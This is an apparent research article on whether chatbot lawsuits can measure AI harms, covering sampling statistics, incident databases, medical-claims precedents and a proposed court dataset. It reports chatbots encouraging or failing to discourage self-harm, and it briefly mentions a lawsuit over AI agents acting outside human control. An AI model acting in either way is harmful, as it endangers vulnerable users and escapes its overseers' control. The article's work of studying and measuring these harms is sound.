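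Researchers don't know what share of each type of failure becomes visible in court records, so they can't divide the number of suits by that share to find the total number of cases. The total depends heavily on the share assumed. Twenty suits would imply 400 cases if 5% became visible and 4,000 if 0.5% did.

The share of harms that lead to lawsuits also changes over time. A family that reads about *Raine* is more likely to search a relative's phone. Law firms advertise for clients, too. The Raines' law firm tells readers that they may have a claim if a chatbot harmed them or a loved one through suicide, violence or stalking (Edelson, 2026). Coordinating suits before one judge makes each additional case cheaper to bring. If these changes doubled the share of cases that lawyers accepted, the number of suits would double even if chatbots had become no more dangerous.

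These biases matter less for showing that a failure is possible, since one authentic transcript is enough for that.

### What a random sample would find

A random sample avoids this selection because every chat has the same chance of inclusion. Suppose researchers could search 20 million randomly chosen chats, as many as OpenAI had to give The New York Times. A pattern that occurs once in a million chats would appear about 20 times. The count would vary by chance, usually between about 12 and 31, a range narrow enough to tell a common failure from one ten times rarer.

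In a sample of 20 million chats, a pattern that occurs once in 100 million chats would appear 0.2 times on average. The chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. If the researchers found nothing, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one in 6.7 million.

If people have a billion conversations a week with a chatbot, a failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations will happen about 500 times a year. A few of those failures might end in deaths and lawsuits, so plaintiffs could reveal a pattern that even a very large sample of conversations would probably miss. Sampling would work much better for common harms that lead to few lawsuits, such as poor medical advice.

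A sample of separate chats also rarely records what happened to the user afterwards, and it omits the kind of long chat history that mattered in *Raine*. Sampling whole accounts would preserve that history but intrude more on users' privacy.

### OpenAI's estimates of suicidal users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Mengesha and colleagues still relied on this estimate in 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer one. By their figures, ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so the same percentage would be nearly 1.3 million people.

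Most of these people have not been harmed by ChatGPT, and some may have been helped. The figure measures how often dangerous conversations with the chatbot occur, so it could serve as the denominator when calculating a rate of bad responses.

OpenAI cautions that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the result. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The method could also miss people who hide their intentions. Outsiders can't check for either error without access to a sample.

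Mengesha and colleagues used the estimate to ask whether chatbots were becoming safer for suicidal people. They combined it with web traffic and user figures to estimate how many conversations Americans had with chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They then applied OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
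| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the number of bad responses rose by two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. The steep rise in lawsuits could reflect the growing number of bad responses, but it would not show the fall in risk per conversation. Many suits filed in 2026 concern conversations from 2025 or earlier, so they reveal little about current models.

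The estimates are rough because they assume that 0.15% was the right share throughout both years and for every company's chatbot. The test results come from what OpenAI calls "challenging" conversations, so applying them to all conversations about suicide probably overstates the number of bad responses. The estimated improvement depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own tests. Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. When they allowed for errors in the estimates, their model showed a 59% chance that use was rising while the risk per conversation was falling, and about a 10% chance that both were rising. The remaining cases had no clear result.

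### Why news databases can't check the courts

Comparing lawsuits with incident databases may not fully correct the bias in lawsuits, because the databases partly depend on lawsuits too. The two best known, the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), collect news reports, and journalists often learn about chatbot harms from lawsuits.

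The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT-Linked Suicides and Psychological Harm* (2025) records news of the seven suits from November 2025 as an incident. The suits concern several people's deaths and breakdowns over many months, but the entry exists because lawyers filed the suits together. If the families had settled privately, the monitor might have had no entry.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from these two databases and a third, AIAAIC, and used one news article to represent each entry. They classify legal action as a response to an incident. News coverage is a sensible source for studying how companies and governments respond to failures, but it can't show how many failures drew no response, because those are much less likely to make the news.

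Court filings also draw on press reports. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over AI agents that had acted outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) supports its list of incidents with articles from The New York Times, the BBC and ABC News. A researcher who found the same intrusion in the complaint, a newspaper and an incident database might think three independent sources had confirmed it, when all three could rest on one reporter's work.

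This dependence makes a method called capture-recapture unreliable. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Researchers can similarly use the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many harms neither list recorded.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases of harm, of which 50 lead to lawsuits and 100 appear in the news. A researcher who has only these two lists can estimate the total by multiplying their lengths and dividing by the number of cases on both. If the lists are independent, about five cases will be on both, and the estimate will be 50 × 100 ÷ 5, or 1,000. If reporters cover 40 of the 50 lawsuits because they are lawsuits, the estimate falls to 50 × 100 ÷ 40, or 125. The researcher would miss seven-eighths of the cases and might take the large overlap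 as proof that both lists were nearly complete.

Counting entries can also overstate the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

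The AI Incident Database had two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations in them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase. One concerned chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The other was OpenAI's estimate of how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and a company that published no such estimate would have looked safer.

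### Three precedents from medicine

Medicine has been learning from lawsuits for much longer, and its best example suggests that biased data can still be valuable. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, partly because its members' malpractice insurance had become expensive. Anaesthetists read insurers' files on closed claims, including those settled privately, and recorded each case on a standard form.

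The project's first important finding came from 14 of its first 900 claims, in which healthy patients' hearts had unexpectedly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. An anaesthetist might see one such case in a career and treat it as a freak event. By reading the 14 together, the reviewers could look for shared warning signs and delays in treatment.

*Adverse Respiratory Events in Anesthesia* (Caplan et al., 1990) found a larger pattern in breathing problems, which accounted for 522 of 1,541 claims. Of those patients, 85% had died or suffered brain damage. Often the patient was getting too little air, or the breathing tube had gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. The reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most of these injuries. Their findings strengthened the case for blood-oxygen monitors and for devices that detect carbon dioxide in the breath. The society made blood-oxygen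 monitoring standard from 1990 and soon required a carbon dioxide check after a tube was inserted.

The project could not show how often anaesthesia went wrong, because it had no count of the operations that went well. Its claims were good for suggesting what to fix, but much less useful for measuring whether a fix had worked. *Trends in Anesthesia-Related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney et al., 2006) found that the most serious injuries had become a smaller share of claims between 1975 and 2000, but the decline seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors.

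Knowing how a case ended can also bias reviewers' judgment of it. In a 1991 experiment, Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave anaesthetists descriptions of the same treatment with different outcomes. When the injury was permanent instead of temporary, the share who judged the care appropriate fell by about 30 percentage points. Someone who reads Adam Raine's chats now knows that he died by suicide, and will probably find the warning signs more obvious than they would have been at the time.

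The Harvard Medical Practice Study measured how many negligent injuries do not lead to malpractice claims. Its researchers reviewed about 30,000 randomly chosen 1984 records from New York hospitals for injuries caused by negligent care, then searched for malpractice claims by the same patients. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) reported that only eight of 280 negligently injured patients had made a claim. After adjusting for how the study chose its records, the researchers estimated the rate at about 1.5%.

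Most of the 47 claims in the study also came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. The visibility formula can't capture this because it only measures how many real harms surface. A chatbot dataset needs to allow for suits in which the chatbot did nothing wrong, or in which the harm would have happened anyway.

Researchers could use the Harvard design to study chatbots by taking a random sample of accounts, having clinicians look for dangerous responses, and checking which ones led to a complaint or lawsuit. This would give an estimate of the visibility rate. The hard part would be learning what happened to the users. Hospital records usually contain some information about the patient's injury, but a chat may end without showing whether the user was harmed.

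Isotretinoin, an acne drug long sold as Accutane, shows how litigation can swamp a reporting system. Thousands of patients sued, claiming the drug had given them inflammatory bowel disease, and their lawyers also sent reports to the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected side effects. Stobaugh, Deepak and Ehrenpreis (2013), in *Alleged Isotretinoin-Associated Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, counted 2,214 reports linking the drug to the disease between 2003 and 2011. Lawyers had sent 1,944 of them, or 88%, compared with 3.6% of reports for all drugs.

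Drug regulators often look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. Suppose regulators had 10,000 reports of other problems with isotretinoin. Without the reports from lawyers, 270 reports of bowel disease would be 2.6% of the total. With them, 2,214 would be 18%, so the signal would look about seven times as strong even though the drug's effects were the same. The reported illnesses could all be real, but many people develop bowel disease without taking isotretinoin. Studies with comparison groups gave mixed results, and combined analyses found no clear increase in risk.

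Stobaugh and colleagues could measure the distortion only because the American database recorded who had sent each report, which let them separate the lawyers' reports from those of doctors and patients.

### What an AI court dataset should record

A useful dataset would need much more than case names and verdicts. Each field below addresses a problem that has already arisen with chatbot suits or medical claims.

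| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Event and suit numbers | A separate number for each event, linked to every suit about it | At least 37 suits concern one shooting |
| Route to discovery | Who first connected the harm with AI, and whether a lawyer, reporter, relative or official brought it to light | Shows how lawsuits and publicity shape the sample |
| Dates | When the harm happened, when the company learned of it, when someone sued, and when each document became public | Separates current risks from old ones |
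| System | Exact model version, product, settings and safeguards in use | A model can change without changing its name |
| Harm | Type and severity, described separately from the legal claim | One harm can support several legal theories |
| Status of each fact | Alleged, admitted, disputed or found by a court, with the source | Most suits end without a finding |
| Log | Complete, partial or missing, who selected it, and what the court redacted | Counts from excerpts can mislead |
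| Monitoring | Scores made at the time, later scores, alerts, human review and any outside report | Separates *undetected*, *unanswered* and *unreported* dangers |
| Other causes | Earlier illness, other people's actions and the defendant's explanation | A suit does not prove that the chatbot caused the harm |
| Exposure | Number of users or conversations for the same product and period | Supplies the denominator for a rate |
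| Coding | Who classified the case, whether they knew the outcome, and how often coders agreed | Reveals hindsight and unreliable labels |

Every data field should distinguish "no" from "unknown". A complaint may not mention an alert because there was none, because the plaintiff couldn't find out, or because the lawyers left it out. In many chatbot cases, most of the monitoring data would have to be recorded as "unknown" until discovery. If researchers read empty cells as "no alert", they would overcount undetected dangers.

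Coders also have to update entries as cases progress. A coder who used only the original complaint in *Raine* would miss OpenAI's claim of more than 100 referrals to help. Each entry should include its earlier versions so that researchers can see how often the company's records contradict the initial allegations.

Even small collections of cases need to be checked for duplicates. The 12 legal entries that Mansi and Riedl gathered include two lawsuits listed twice, because both trackers they used had recorded them. Researchers could find these duplicates by matching court docket numbers, but they would need an event number to connect different people's suits over the same shooting.

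The greatest gain would come from files that never reach the public docket. The anaesthesia project could learn from confidential settlements because insurers let its reviewers read closed files. Insurers that cover AI companies could give reviewers the same access, provided the reviewers published only coded facts and removed anything that identified a user. If large AI companies pay many claims themselves, as they may, they would have to open their own files, and a court might have to relax its protective orders.

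A pilot could be small, since the private suits known so far concern only about thirty events. Two coders could read each public file separately and compare their answers. A second team could limit hindsight bias by classifying the available transcripts with the endings removed, mixed with chats from people who came to no known harm.
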